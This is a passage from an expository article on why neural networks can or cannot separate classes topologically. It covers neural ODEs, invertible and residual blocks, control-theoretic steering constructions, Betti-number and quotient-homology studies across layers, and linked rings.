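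The success in the plane is consistent with the theorem because a finite sample of the ring has gaps. During training, the flow first pushed the inner class against the ring and stretched it. Then the ring broke open between two sampled points, and the inner class passed through the gap. The number of velocity evaluations the solver needed rose sharply. On the one-dimensional data, this number nearly doubled during training without augmentation but hardly rose with augmentation.

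Squeezing through gaps also led to errors on new points. Dupont and colleagues removed slices of the data from the training set, such as all points at angles between 0 and 36 degrees, and tested the models on those slices. The plain neural ODE did much worse on them than on its training data, presumably because the flow had passed through the empty slices. The augmented model had almost no error on the removed slices.

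They then compared the two kinds of model on three sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR10 (photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships) and SVHN (house numbers). For images, augmentation means adding channels of zeros to the colour channels. The two models had the same number of weights, and the table gives their average test accuracy over five runs.

| Data set | Neural ODE | With added channels |
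|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| SVHN | 81.0% | 83.5% |

The augmented flows also required less computation. To reach a training loss of 0.8 on CIFAR10, the plain model needed about 100 velocity evaluations and the augmented one about 50. Some plain models needed more than 1,000, and their training became unstable. More dimensions did not always help. On MNIST, adding 100 channels increased both the loss and the number of evaluations.

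These were small models, and ordinary residual networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The results show that extra channels make small neural ODEs easier to train, but not that the plain models failed because one class of images surrounded another.

### How far a flow can stretch a gap

The Lipschitz constant L of a vector field limits how quickly the flow can pull points apart. If two points are a distance D apart, their velocities differ by at most LD, so D cannot grow faster than at the rate LD. After time T, the distance is at most

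e^(LT) × the starting distance.

This is Grönwall's lemma. The same reasoning shows that the distance is at least e^(−LT) times its starting value. Since this factor is never zero, it gives a second proof that trajectories cannot meet.

Suppose a flow has to open a gap of 0.01 in the ring to a width of 1 so that the disc can pass through. It must stretch the gap by a factor of 100, so LT must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6. For a gap of 0.001, LT must be at least 6.9. The required LT grows slowly as the gap shrinks, which explains how a flow can separate a finite sample. But as the sample becomes denser, the gaps shrink towards zero and the required LT grows without bound. By comparison, the lifting field above has LT = 2 on the disc and the ring, however many points they contain.

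The bound can also be used in reverse. If a flow can stretch distances by at most a factor e^L, points that end far apart must already have been apart when they entered it. Jiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Flow to Self-Supervised Representations*, apply this to an image network trained without labels. They train it together with a flow that carries the network's representations towards well-separated targets, then discard the flow. Under further assumptions that match classes to targets, the network itself must have separated the classes. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. With L = 4.6, the starting distance may be only a hundredth of the final one.

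### Residual blocks that cannot merge points

*Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly stricter version of the test for merging points. If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the residual block x + g(x) is invertible. The inverse has no formula, but a simple iteration finds it. The first guess for x is the output y, and each step replaces the guess with y − g(guess). Each step multiplies the error by at most c, so ten steps with c = 1/2 reduce it by a factor of about 1,000.

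Such a block multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. This factor is always less than 2, so stretching a gap from 0.01 to 1 takes at least seven blocks.

The condition of Behrmann and colleagues is sufficient for a block to be invertible, but not necessary. The block x + 2x is invertible, although its added part has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The block x − 2x is also invertible, and it maps x to −x, which no flow on a line can do. Invertibility is therefore a weaker property than being the result of a flow. Blocks that meet the condition stay closer to flows because, on a line, they preserve the order of points.

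Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training five such blocks to turn x into −x for numbers between −10 and 10. The mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as for a network that always outputs 0. With one extra coordinate, the error fell below 10⁻¹⁰.

Kuehn and colleagues use a similar condition to describe when narrow residual networks have the same limits as flows. Their block computes εx + δf(x), and they study the ratio α = δ/ε. The network can isolate the disc only at intermediate values of α. It cannot do so if α is below 1/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of f. It also cannot do so if α is very large, because the block then behaves almost like a plain layer.

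Their experiments are consistent with this. When they trained residual networks of width two on the disc and ring, a tunnel usually did not appear with standard starting weights, but one did appear when they scaled those weights closer to zero. So whether a narrow residual network has the limits of a flow can depend on the scale of its starting weights.

### Whether real classes surround one another

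The disc and the ring were chosen to be hard to separate. Olah thinks photographs of cats are unlikely to completely surround photographs of dogs, though higher-dimensional analogues of linked rings might occur in such data.

The obstruction also requires a single class to surround the other. If the ring is cut into three equal sectors, each with its own label, a linear classifier can get every point right without any hidden layers. The score for a sector is u · x, where u is an arrow of length 1 that points to the middle of the sector, and the score for the disc is always 1/3. A point in the disc is less than 1/3 from the origin, so each sector's score is below 1/3 and the disc has the highest score. A point in the ring is at most 60 degrees from the middle of its sector, so that sector's score is at least half the point's distance from the origin, which is more than 1/3. In a data set with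 hundreds of classes, many classes can together surround another without causing this problem.

High-dimensional data may also need no extra dimensions. Olah cites a theorem that 2n + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any n-dimensional shapes. A CIFAR10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers. If each class formed a 100-dimensional surface, 202 dimensions would be enough to separate the classes, and the images already have far more. However, nobody knows whether image classes form such surfaces, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a flow that separates them.

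The most direct evidence comes from networks that cannot merge points or add dimensions. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each block splits the representation into halves (x, y) and returns (y, x + F(y)), up to a rearrangement of the coordinates. Subtracting F(y) undoes this exactly for any F. The blocks are homeomorphisms, so the proof about surrounded classes applies to them even though they are not small steps along a vector field.

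The network kept 150,528 coordinates through all 100 blocks. Its error was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a standard residual network with a similar number of weights. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer channels in the early layers, though they did not search widely for better settings. A second version, which added channels of zeros, matched the 24.7% but used 181 million weights instead of 29 million.

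After the last invertible block, the network averages each channel over the image and applies ReLU before the linear layer, so its final cuts are not flat. But these operations never add dimensions, and by the softplus argument above they cannot isolate a class that one other class surrounds. If such arrangements were common in ImageNet and narrow tunnels could not avoid them, a network of this kind should have done much worse.

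Behrmann and colleagues found that their condition also reduced accuracy only slightly. They limited the Lipschitz constant of each weight matrix to a chosen value and compared the results with those of the same architecture without the limit. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. CIFAR100 is a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes.

| Limit on each weight matrix | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
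|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 6.69 | 23.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 6.78 | 24.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 8.71 | 29.45 |

These networks padded the images with zeros to 16 channels, so they had extra dimensions from the beginning. The increase in error under the strictest limit probably comes more from how little each block could stretch the data than from topology.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a topological threshold in CIFAR10 by adding zero to seven channels of zeros to a neural ODE. In the larger models, the test loss fell more slowly after the third added channel, which brings the number of dimensions to 2p. They present this as support for their theorem about homeomorphisms. But their models ended in a linear layer, and for such models their other theorem requires only one extra coordinate per class, or ten in all. A single added channel supplies 1,024, so the second and third channels must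 have helped for some other reason, such as making the field easier to learn.

*Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) supports this reading. It repeated the image experiments of Dupont and colleagues with several forms of augmentation, and describes the benefits in high dimensions as subtle, with somewhat better performance and fewer velocity evaluations. On CIFAR10, models whose extra channels started at zero needed many evaluations, while models that computed the starting values with a learned input layer needed fewer. Both kinds had extra dimensions, so the topological obstruction cannot explain the difference.

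## The view that classification is steering points to chosen regions

A flow does not need extra dimensions if it only has to separate a finite list of training points. The points have empty space between them, and in the plane a flow can move one point around another. Several mathematicians have used this fact to explain classification in terms of control theory, the study of how to steer a system by adjusting its inputs.

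### Weights as controls

Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua (2021), in *Neural ODE Control for Classification, Approximation and Transport*, treat the weights of a neural ODE as such inputs. The general form of the model is

dx/dt = W(t) σ(A(t)x + b(t)),

where x is the position of a data point. The matrices W and A and the vector b are the controls, and time plays the part of depth, so a schedule of controls is the continuous version of a network's list of weights. Each class has a target region, such as one side of a fixed hyperplane. Training is then a search for a schedule that brings every point into its class's region by the final time T.

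All the points share one schedule, so they cannot be steered individually. Control theorists call this simultaneous control. The targets are regions rather than single points because a flow cannot send two different points to the same place, however similar they are.

This formulation avoids the topological objection only for finite samples. The plane stays connected when a finite set of points is removed, so any point can move to any unoccupied place along a path that avoids the other points. No such path leads out of the centre of a solid ring, but a sampled ring has gaps, and the flows that Dupont and colleagues trained moved the inner class out through one of them.

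### Freezing half of the space

Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua need only one neuron at a time. With ReLU, the equation becomes

dx/dt = w ReLU(a · x + b),

where w and a are now vectors and b is a number. The hyperplane a · x + b = 0 cuts the space in two. On the side where a · x + b is negative, nothing moves. On the other side every point moves in the direction w, at a speed proportional to its distance from the hyperplane.

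Let a have length 1, and let s be a point's distance from the hyperplane on the moving side. Then s changes at the rate (a · w)s, so the angle between w and a determines the kind of motion.

- If w is perpendicular to a, the distance s stays constant. Each point slides parallel to the hyperplane at a steady speed, and after time t it has moved by tsw.
- If w = −a, the distance shrinks by a factor e^(−t). This squeezes the moving half of the space towards the hyperplane. After 2.3 units of time every point is ten times closer, but none ever arrives.
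- If w = a, the distance grows by a factor e^t, and the points spread out.

A hyperplane far from the data moves all the points almost rigidly. Points at distances of 100 and 101 from it differ in speed by only 1%.

The construction repeats a short cycle.

1. Place the hyperplane so that the points to leave alone lie on the frozen side.
2. Slide, squeeze or spread the points on the other side for as long as necessary.
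3. Switch to new values of w, a and b, which puts the hyperplane somewhere else.

Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua use these moves to bring the points to their regions one after another. The method needs at least two dimensions, because on a line no direction is perpendicular to a, and squeezing and spreading alone cannot change the order of the points.

Each sliding point moves at a constant velocity, like the points in the field that lifted the disc out of the plane. A single residual block, x + tw ReLU(a · x + b), therefore reproduces the whole stage exactly. Replacing t with −t undoes the stage, even when t is too large for the block to pass the earlier test for whether points merge.

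### Four points, one switch

XOR (exclusive or) is the standard small example of classes that no line can separate. Class A contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The segments joining the two points of each class cross at the centre of the square, so the centre would have to lie on both sides of any line separating the classes, which is impossible.

Both B points lie on the line x + y = 1, with one A point on each side, so two sliding stages are enough.

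In stage 1, points with x + y ≤ 1/2 stay still, including (0, 0). All other points move with velocity (x + y − 1/2)(1, −1) for 4 units of time. The B points have velocity (1/2)(1, −1) and the point (1, 1) has velocity (3/2)(1, −1), so (1, 1) moves three times as far.

*Switch.* Move the line to x + y = 3/2 and reverse the direction.

In stage 2, every point with x + y ≤ 3/2 stays fixed. Elsewhere, the velocity is (x + y − 3/2) times (−1, 1) for 12 units of time. Only the second A point moves, and it returns to where it began.

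| | First A point | Second A point | First B point | Second B point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| After stage 1 | (0, 0) | (7, −5) | (3, −2) | (2, −1) |
| After stage 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −2) | (2, −1) |

The difference x − y is now 0 for both A points, and 5 and 3 for the B points, so the line x − y = 3/2 separates the classes. No two points met. The second B point passed through (1, 0), where the first B point had started, but only after the first had left.

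The switch is necessary only if the final boundary has to run in that direction. After stage 1, the line 5x + 7y = 1/2 already separates the classes, since 5x + 7y is 0 at both A points, 1 at one B point and 3 at the other. A single residual block with one neuron therefore makes XOR linearly separable.

### Moving clusters together

Steering points individually takes many switches. Álvarez-López, Orive-Illera and Zuazua (2023), in *Cluster-based classification with neural ODEs via control*, put the earlier requirement at three switches for every point of the smaller class. They reduced it by moving d points at once, where d is the dimension of the space. If the smaller class has n points, their method needs

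4⌈n/d⌉ − 1

switches, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The method needs the points to be in general position. In the plane, this means no three lie on a line, and in three dimensions also that no four lie on a plane. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1, and moving the points slightly fixes any data set that doesn't. In d dimensions, any d points of one class then determine a hyperplane that contains no other data point. Two parallel hyperplanes, one close to it on each side, enclose those d points and no other data points. The flow moves the points in this thin slab into the target region and leaves everything else in place.

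The XOR example used such a slab, between x + y = 1/2 and x + y = 3/2. It needed only two stages because only one point lay beyond the slab, so stage 2 could run for exactly as long as that point took to return. When several points lie beyond the slab at different distances, no single duration brings them all back, but four stages can. As we cross the slab, the first stage makes the displacement rise from zero, the second stops the rise, the third makes the displacement fall, and the fourth stops it at zero.

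The second and fourth stages are needed because the speed of a ReLU field grows without limit with distance from the hyperplane. Álvarez-López and colleagues also considered a truncated ReLU, min(1, ReLU(z)), whose speed levels off. It needs two stages per cluster, and a triangular function that is zero outside an interval needs one. The table shows the number of switches that guarantees separation when each class has 30 points.

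| Dimension | ReLU, one point at a time | ReLU, clusters | Truncated ReLU, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 59 | 29 |
| 10 | 90 | 11 | 5 |
| 30 | 90 | 3 | 1 |

These are guarantees for the least favourable labels. When points of the same class start near each other, as they usually do in real data, fewer switches may be enough. To find out how many are typical, Álvarez-López and colleagues analysed a simpler method that cuts the space only at right angles to one of the coordinate axes, for two classes of N points scattered independently at random. The probability that it needs no switch at all is

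1 − (1 − 2/C)^d,

where C is the number of ways to choose N objects from 2N. With five points in each class, this is about 8% in 10 dimensions and 55% in 100. With ten points in each class it is only about 0.1% in 100 dimensions.

Álvarez-López and colleagues rightly present this as a benefit of high dimension, but the flow contributes little to it. Their method needs no switch exactly when a single cut along one axis already separates the classes. The flow then only has to move the two classes to a boundary fixed in advance, which a trained last layer would make unnecessary.

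Depth can also be exchanged for width. In the slab construction, all four stages slide points parallel to the same hyperplanes, so none of them changes how far a point is from those hyperplanes. A layer with four neurons could therefore apply them all at once. Álvarez-López, Hadi Slimane and Zuazua (2024), in *Interplay between depth and width for interpolation in neural ODEs*, quantified this exchange for the harder task of sending each of N points to its own exact target. With p neurons at a time, 2⌈N/p⌉ − 1 switches are enough in two or more dimensions. A hundred points take 199 switches with one neuron, 19 with ten and one with a hundred. The total number of neurons over all stages is about 2N in each case, so this method doesn't save neurons by favouring either depth or width.

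### What happens to the points nobody sampled

For 1,000 points from the disc and 2,000 from the ring, the cluster method has a bound of 1,999 switches. Doubling the sample would double the bound, because it depends on how many points there are to steer, not on the shape of the classes.

The resulting flow would also classify new points poorly. It moves disc points two at a time, each pair in a strip of the plane, and leaves the space outside the strips where it was. A new point from the disc that falls between the strips stays with the ring, so the network assigns it to the ring. Wider strips would catch more of the disc, but they would also move more of the ring, because every line through the disc crosses the ring on both sides. Álvarez-López and colleagues acknowledge that fitting every training point in this way often leads to poor performance on new data.

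To predict well, a flow has to move whole regions correctly. Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua had already shown that a flow can steer regions, except for thin strips between them. In 2026, researchers from the same school used this idea to bound prediction error.

### Steering cells, and a rate for new data

Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026), in *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, study the model

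dx/dt = Σ wᵢ ReLU(aᵢ · x + bᵢt + cᵢ),

with p neurons in the sum. The weights never switch. Time enters only through the term bᵢt, which makes each neuron's hyperplane drift across the space at a constant speed. They prove that 2N neurons are enough to send N distinct points to N distinct targets exactly, in two or more dimensions.

Their second theorem concerns any finite number of separate, closed, bounded convex cells, each with a chosen target. With enough neurons, the flow can carry each whole cell into an arbitrarily small ball around its target. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the disc and the ring. The ring is not convex, so we would first have to cut it into convex pieces with gaps between them, and the disc could leave through a gap. The points in the gaps may end up anywhere.

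This lets a flow approximate two statistical methods. A histogram estimator divides the space into equal cubes and predicts, for each cube, the average of the training values inside it. A nearest-neighbour estimator predicts the value of the closest training point, which divides the space into one cell per training point. Álvarez-López and colleagues shave a thin layer off the edges of the cells so that they no longer touch, then use the flow to squeeze each trimmed cell into a small ball around its predicted value. The expected error is then at most a constant times the sum of the statistical method's error, the share of the data in the shaved layers, and the square of the balls' radius.

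The theorem concerns regression, in which the network has to reproduce a function y that sends each input to a point in the same space. The training values contain no noise. The function is Hölder continuous with exponent α, which means that |y(x) − y(x′)| is at most a constant times |x − x′|^α, with α between 0 and 1. For N training points drawn independently, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as

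N^(−2α/(2α + d)) for the histogram version, and

(log N / N)^(2α/d) for the nearest-neighbour version.

The first rate requires the inputs' probability density to have an upper limit. The second also requires the density to have a positive lower limit throughout a cube, so no region of the cube can have zero probability.

Classification usually breaks these assumptions, because labels jump at the border between two classes and Hölder functions are continuous. But the disc and the ring fit the histogram version, because the density may be zero in the empty band between them, where y can change gradually from one target to the other. In the plane, with α = 1, the expected squared error falls like 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. The bound never reaches zero, so it is consistent with the earlier limit on flows of the plane.

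The rates become useless in high dimensions. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the error under the histogram rate requires about 64 times as much data. For CIFAR10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the factor is 2^1537. Real images presumably occupy a tiny part of that space, but neither rate accounts for this.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. The width the proof requires grows faster than any power of N because it includes a factor exponential in 1/s, where s is the smallest gap between two cells. Halving the gap squares that factor. Álvarez-López and colleagues describe the requirement as sufficient rather than sharp. They prove that suitable weights exist for each training set, but leave open whether training would find them.

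### Reading the moves

In lecture slides on control and machine learning, Zuazua (2023) lists "explainability" and opening the black box among the aims. The constructed networks are explainable in the sense that a reader can trace any point through them by hand, using the hyperplane, direction and duration of each stage.

Tracing the moves in the XOR example reveals a fault. Take the new point (0.9, 0.9), whose nearest neighbour in the training data is the A point (1, 1). Its sum x + y is 1.8. Stage 1 moves it by 5.2 times (1, −1), and stage 2 brings it back by 3.6 times the same vector, so it finishes at (2.5, −0.7), where x − y is 3.2 and the network assigns it to class B. This happens because we chose the length of stage 2 to return one particular point, and anything closer to the line x + y = 3/2 returns more slowly and has not fully returned when the stage ends. Stopping after stage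 1 and using the tilted boundary 5x + 7y = 1/2 only partly fixes this. Stage 1 moves (0.9, 0.9) to a position where 5x + 7y is 0.4, narrowly on the A side, but it moves a new point at (0.85, 0.85) to where 5x + 7y is 0.6, so that point still ends up in class B.

An explanation this good is possible because somebody designed the schedule. A trained network instead gets its weights from gradient descent, the usual method of training by many small corrections. So the control view explains trained networks only if training produces procedures like the designed ones.

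### What training finds instead

Álvarez-López, Orive-Illera and Zuazua made the most direct comparison. They drew ten random data sets, each with 30 points per class, in dimensions from 2 to 60. They trained single-neuron models with the truncated ReLU and looked for the smallest number of switches at which the trained models could still classify all ten sets. They rejected a number if all 20 random starts failed on any data set.

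In 7, 10, 15, 20 and 60 dimensions, the smallest number of switches that worked in training was the number in Álvarez-López and colleagues' construction. In 30 dimensions, training needed more. The plane was the hardest case. The construction guarantees that a schedule with 29 switches separates each data set, but gradient descent with 37 switches classified only five of the ten, and the researchers found no larger number that worked for the other five.

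The matches are weaker evidence than they look. In the higher dimensions, the predicted numbers of switches are 1 and 3, which leaves little room for disagreement. In 60 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any 60 points in general position, whatever their labels, so the flow only had to bring them to the prescribed boundary. Most importantly, the experiment only counted switches, and two schedules with five switches each can move the points in completely different ways.

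The 2026 experiments suggest that trained networks do not work the way the constructions do. In eight dimensions, with 5,000 training points and a smooth function to learn, a trained model with 51 neurons had a test error of 0.043, compared with 0.090 for the nearest-neighbour estimator that the theory uses as its benchmark. The model had 926 parameters, while the estimator stores 80,000 numbers. For this many points, the construction in the theorem on exact targets would use 10,000 neurons, and the one in the theorem on cells would use far more. A model with 51 neurons cannot be steering 5,000 cells separately, so it must have learned a simpler flow that exploits the regularity of the function. The proof therefore does not describe what the network learned.

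A second experiment tested whether time dependence matters for regions. Álvarez-López and colleagues divided a square into a checkerboard and trained flows to send the even cells to one corner and the odd cells to the opposite one. The two-by-two board is the XOR arrangement with solid squares in place of points. The model with drifting hyperplanes separated the two classes on boards of up to four by four, though less precisely on the largest. A model with the same number of parameters but a fixed field did not separate them, and the gap between the two models widened as the board grew.

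They attribute the failure to a limitation of fixed fields. When the field never changes, a point that reaches another point's starting place must follow the same path from there on. In the XOR example, the second B point did this during stage 1, which was harmless because both points belonged to the same class. When cells of opposite classes block each other's way, a changing field can move one away before the other arrives and then send them in different directions.

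Single-neuron models would allow a closer comparison than any of these. Each stage of a trained model has one w and one a, so anyone with the weights can check whether the two are nearly perpendicular, which indicates a sliding move, and whether successive hyperplanes come in parallel pairs around a cluster of one class. If so, the constructed procedure fairly describes the trained one; otherwise, an interpreter has to work out the moves afresh for each network.

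## The view that networks separate by folding and merging

A flow cannot make two points meet, so it has to separate classes by moving one past another. Ordinary layers can also fold one part of the space onto another and merge points of the same class, which leaves less to separate. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) argue in *Topology of deep neural networks* that trained classifiers succeed by folding and merging in this way.

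Their simplest example is a pair of concentric circles. The map that takes (x, y) to (|x|, |y|) folds the plane along both axes and puts everything in the positive quadrant. The same two folds separate the disc from the ring. Afterwards x + y is at most √2/3, or about 0.47, for every point of the disc, and at least 2/3 for every point of the ring, so the line x + y = 0.57 divides them. The folds lay the four quarters of the disc on top of each other, and do the same to the ring. They never put a disc point on a ring point, because they don't change a point's distance from the origin.

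The closer the circles are in size, the more folds they need. Two folds leave a quarter of each circle, and a line can separate the quarters only if the outer radius is more than √2 times the inner one. A third fold, along the diagonal, leaves an eighth of each circle and lowers the required ratio to about 1.08.

### Counting pieces, loops and voids

Betti numbers describe how complicated a shape is. The number β₀ counts its separate pieces, β₁ its loops and β₂ its enclosed voids. The disc has one piece and no loops, the ring has one piece and one loop, and a hollow sphere has one piece, no loops and one void. Naitzat and colleagues use the sum of the Betti numbers as a measure of topological complexity.

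A homeomorphism leaves every Betti number unchanged, so a flow does too. Folding can change them. The two folds above turn the ring into a quarter-ring, which has no loop. If a layer changes the Betti numbers of a class, it must have merged some points in that class.

A data set is a finite list of points, so strictly speaking it has as many pieces as points and no loops. Persistent homology instead estimates the Betti numbers of the shape the points came from. It joins every two points that are closer than some distance r, fills in a triangle whenever all three of its corners are joined, does the same in higher dimensions, and counts the pieces and holes in the result. It repeats this process for every value of r.

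For example, 12 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 5/6 form 12 separate pieces when r is below 0.43. At 0.43 neighbouring points join and a loop appears, and at 1.44 the triangles cover the hole and the loop disappears. A feature that lasts over such a wide range of r probably belongs to the underlying shape, whereas one that disappeared at 0.45 would probably be an accident of sampling.

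### Betti numbers through the layers

Naitzat and colleagues built three data sets with known Betti numbers:

- nine discs inside a larger disc with nine matching holes;
- nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class;
- nine nests, each with a ball inside a hollow sphere inside a larger hollow sphere, where the middle sphere belongs to one class and the other two shapes to the other.

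They trained networks without skip connections (the paths that add a residual block's input to its output) until the error was zero on the training data and about 0.01% on new data. Most networks had 15 neurons per layer and between four and ten layers. They trained at least 30 networks of each design and estimated the Betti numbers after every layer. The more than 10,000 experiments the paper reports are these homology computations, run on about 1,300 networks.

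Layers stretch some regions much more than others, so ordinary distances are hard to compare between layers. Naitzat and colleagues instead connected each point to its nearest neighbours (14 for the nine discs) and measured distance as the number of connections along the shortest route. They chose a scale that gave the right Betti numbers for the input and kept it for all later layers.

The Betti numbers fell in every experiment, nearly always to the values for a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, where they occasionally rose from one layer to the next. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with 0, was between the two. The loops of the interlocked rings lasted longest. In shallow networks most of the fall came in the last few layers, while deeper networks spread it more evenly. Naitzat and colleagues see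 this as a reason why depth helps, because a complicated shape takes many steps to simplify.

Naitzat and colleagues repeated the test on four real data sets, including MNIST. The MNIST networks had ten layers of ten neurons and had to distinguish one digit from all the others. To make the computation feasible, the researchers first reduced each image to 50 numbers. The table gives the total of the first three Betti numbers for images of the digit 0.

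| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of the activations is the same as before, but the counts mean little because they depend on the scale, which is 1.5 here. At 2.5 the same input images have a total of 6, and at 3.5 a total of 1. Nobody knows the true Betti numbers of handwritten zeros, so there is no way to choose the right scale.

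### How tanh can lower a Betti number

The tanh results are a puzzle for this view. A tanh layer with an invertible matrix is a homeomorphism, so it should not change the Betti numbers, yet they fell in tanh networks too.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so in the common double-precision format tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 19, and all larger inputs give the same output. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in machine learning, this happens at about 3.5. Naitzat and colleagues suspect that this merging may help explain why networks often work well at low precision, but they report no experiment that varies the precision.

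A simpler possibility is that the estimate of β₀ falls even though no points merge. In the one-dimensional version of the disc and ring, class B consists of two intervals with a gap of 4/3 between them. If we sample each interval at points 1/12 apart, any joining distance between 1/12 and 4/3 correctly gives two pieces. A flow can squeeze the gap, along with the part of class A inside it, to a width of 1/20 and leave the two intervals at their original length, and this map is a homeomorphism. But the gap is now narrower than the spacing of the points, so no joining distance gives two pieces, and the estimate falls from two to one.

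### Close together or merged

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) made the first published challenge to the steady fall a year later, in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*. They trained 100 ReLU networks on the nine discs and found that topological complexity did not decrease steadily from layer to layer and tended to increase during training. They present this as contradicting the earlier result.

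The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Naitzat and colleagues counted features at one scale, while Wheeler and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to features that persist over a wider range of scales. The square of this measure is proportional to the sum of the cubes of these ranges. One loop therefore outweighs nine equal loops combined if its range is 2.1 times as wide as each of theirs, so measured complexity can rise while the number of loops falls from nine to one. Wheeler and colleagues also tracked the loops in the region around the discs, whereas the earlier curves for this data set count the discs themselves. Their result doesn't rule out merging, but it shows that the steady simplification depends on the choice of measure.

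*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) addresses the confusion between closeness and merging with a measure that counts only points the network sends to exactly the same place. The measure relies on how a ReLU network divides its input space into convex regions with flat sides and applies a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) within each one. Such a network can merge points in two ways, by flattening a region or by sending two different regions to overlapping places.

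Beshkov's method looks for the overlaps:

1. Find the regions that contain data points, and the affine map the network applies in each.
2. For a data point p in one region, search another region for a point with exactly the same output as p. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.
3. Glue all such matching points together in the original input, and compute the Betti numbers of the glued shape.

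Beshkov calls the result quotient homology. For a network that computes |x|, the method glues each point of class B's left interval to its mirror image in the right interval, which leaves one piece. For the squeeze described above, it glues nothing, so two pieces remain.

Beshkov reran the experiments on all three simulated data sets, with between 7,500 and 8,000 points each. The Betti numbers computed with persistent homology fell quickly, as Naitzat and colleagues had reported, but those computed with quotient homology fell more slowly on every data set. Much of the early simplification was therefore probably geometric, meaning that the layers had moved pieces close together or distorted them without yet merging them.

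Quotient homology also has sources of error. A network can have far too many regions to list, so the search covers only those that contain data and can miss some merging. It can also produce false positives, because the matching point it finds may lie where no real data would occur. The overlap search ignores flattening, but Beshkov checked for it and found it very rare in these networks.

Another of Beshkov's experiments gives some support to the flow view. Beshkov trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons on four concentric circles or spheres with alternating labels. In the network Beshkov illustrates, overlaps appeared only after the last layer, the linear map from 25 numbers to 2. As far as the method could detect, the hidden layers bent and moved the circles without merging any points. A neural ODE with a linear last layer would have done the same.

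ReLU can be one-to-one on the data even though it isn't one-to-one on the whole space. A ReLU layer merges two points only if every neuron gives the same output for both. Suppose a layer takes points in the plane and has 15 neurons, each active at a given point with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Two active neurons are enough to recover the point if their weight vectors aren't parallel. The chance that fewer than two are active is 16/32,768, or about 0.05%.

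How early the pieces come together also depends on what else the network has to do. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) used the nine discs to train networks that can also run backwards to reconstruct an input from a class label. The pieces joined an average of 3.6 layers later in these networks than in ordinary ones of the same shape and accuracy. Among the reconstructing networks, those whose pieces joined earlier tended to reconstruct worse. Shaw and colleagues used persistent homology, so "joined" here may again mean only "close together". Even so, networks with the same data and accuracy can evidently simplify the data at different layers.

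A linear last layer also doesn't require the Betti numbers to fall. It only needs the classes to be on opposite sides of a flat boundary, whatever their shapes. The flow that solved XOR left each class as two separate points, as it was at the start. Beshkov acknowledges this argument but replies that real networks often merge more than they need to. In neural collapse, long training draws all the examples of a class towards a single point.

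### Linked rings

Another weakness of Betti numbers is that they describe each class on its own. Two interlocked rings have the same Betti numbers as two rings far apart, but only the second pair is linearly separable. Ren and Lim therefore study the linking number, which depends on how the classes are positioned relative to each other.

Imagine a soap film stretched across one ring. The linking number counts how often the other ring passes through the film, with +1 for each passage in one direction and −1 for each passage in the other. Gauss found a formula that needs no film:

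link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³,

where x runs around ring X and y around ring Y. The simplest linked pair, called the Hopf link, consists of

X = (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s).

Ring Y crosses the plane of X at (0, 2, 0), which is outside X, and at (0, 0, 0), which is inside. It passes through the film once, so the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the directions chosen for the rings.

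Ren and Lim prove that no plain ReLU network with three neurons per layer can make these rings linearly separable, however many layers it has. If a point of X lands on a point of Y, no later layer can separate them, so we can assume this never happens.

1. Linearly separable rings have linking number 0. Each ring can shrink to a point on its own side of the boundary without touching the other, and the linking number cannot change while the rings stay apart.
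2. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding a vector is a homeomorphism, so it can change only the sign of the linking number.
3. ReLU doesn't change the linking number. Let every point x move in a straight line to ReLU(x), so that at time t it is at (1 − t)x + t ReLU(x). If one point starts with a larger first coordinate than another, it keeps the larger one until the very end, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. The same is true of the other coordinates. The rings therefore cannot meet on the way, and by assumption they do not meet at the end.
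4. A matrix with no inverse flattens space along some direction. If the flattened rings did not touch, one could slide Y along that direction as far as one liked without hitting X, since sliding doesn't change the flattened picture. Far enough away, a plane would separate the rings and their linking number would be 0. But it is 1 or −1, so flattening must make the rings touch.

The linking number therefore stays at 1 or −1 through every layer, while linear separability requires 0.

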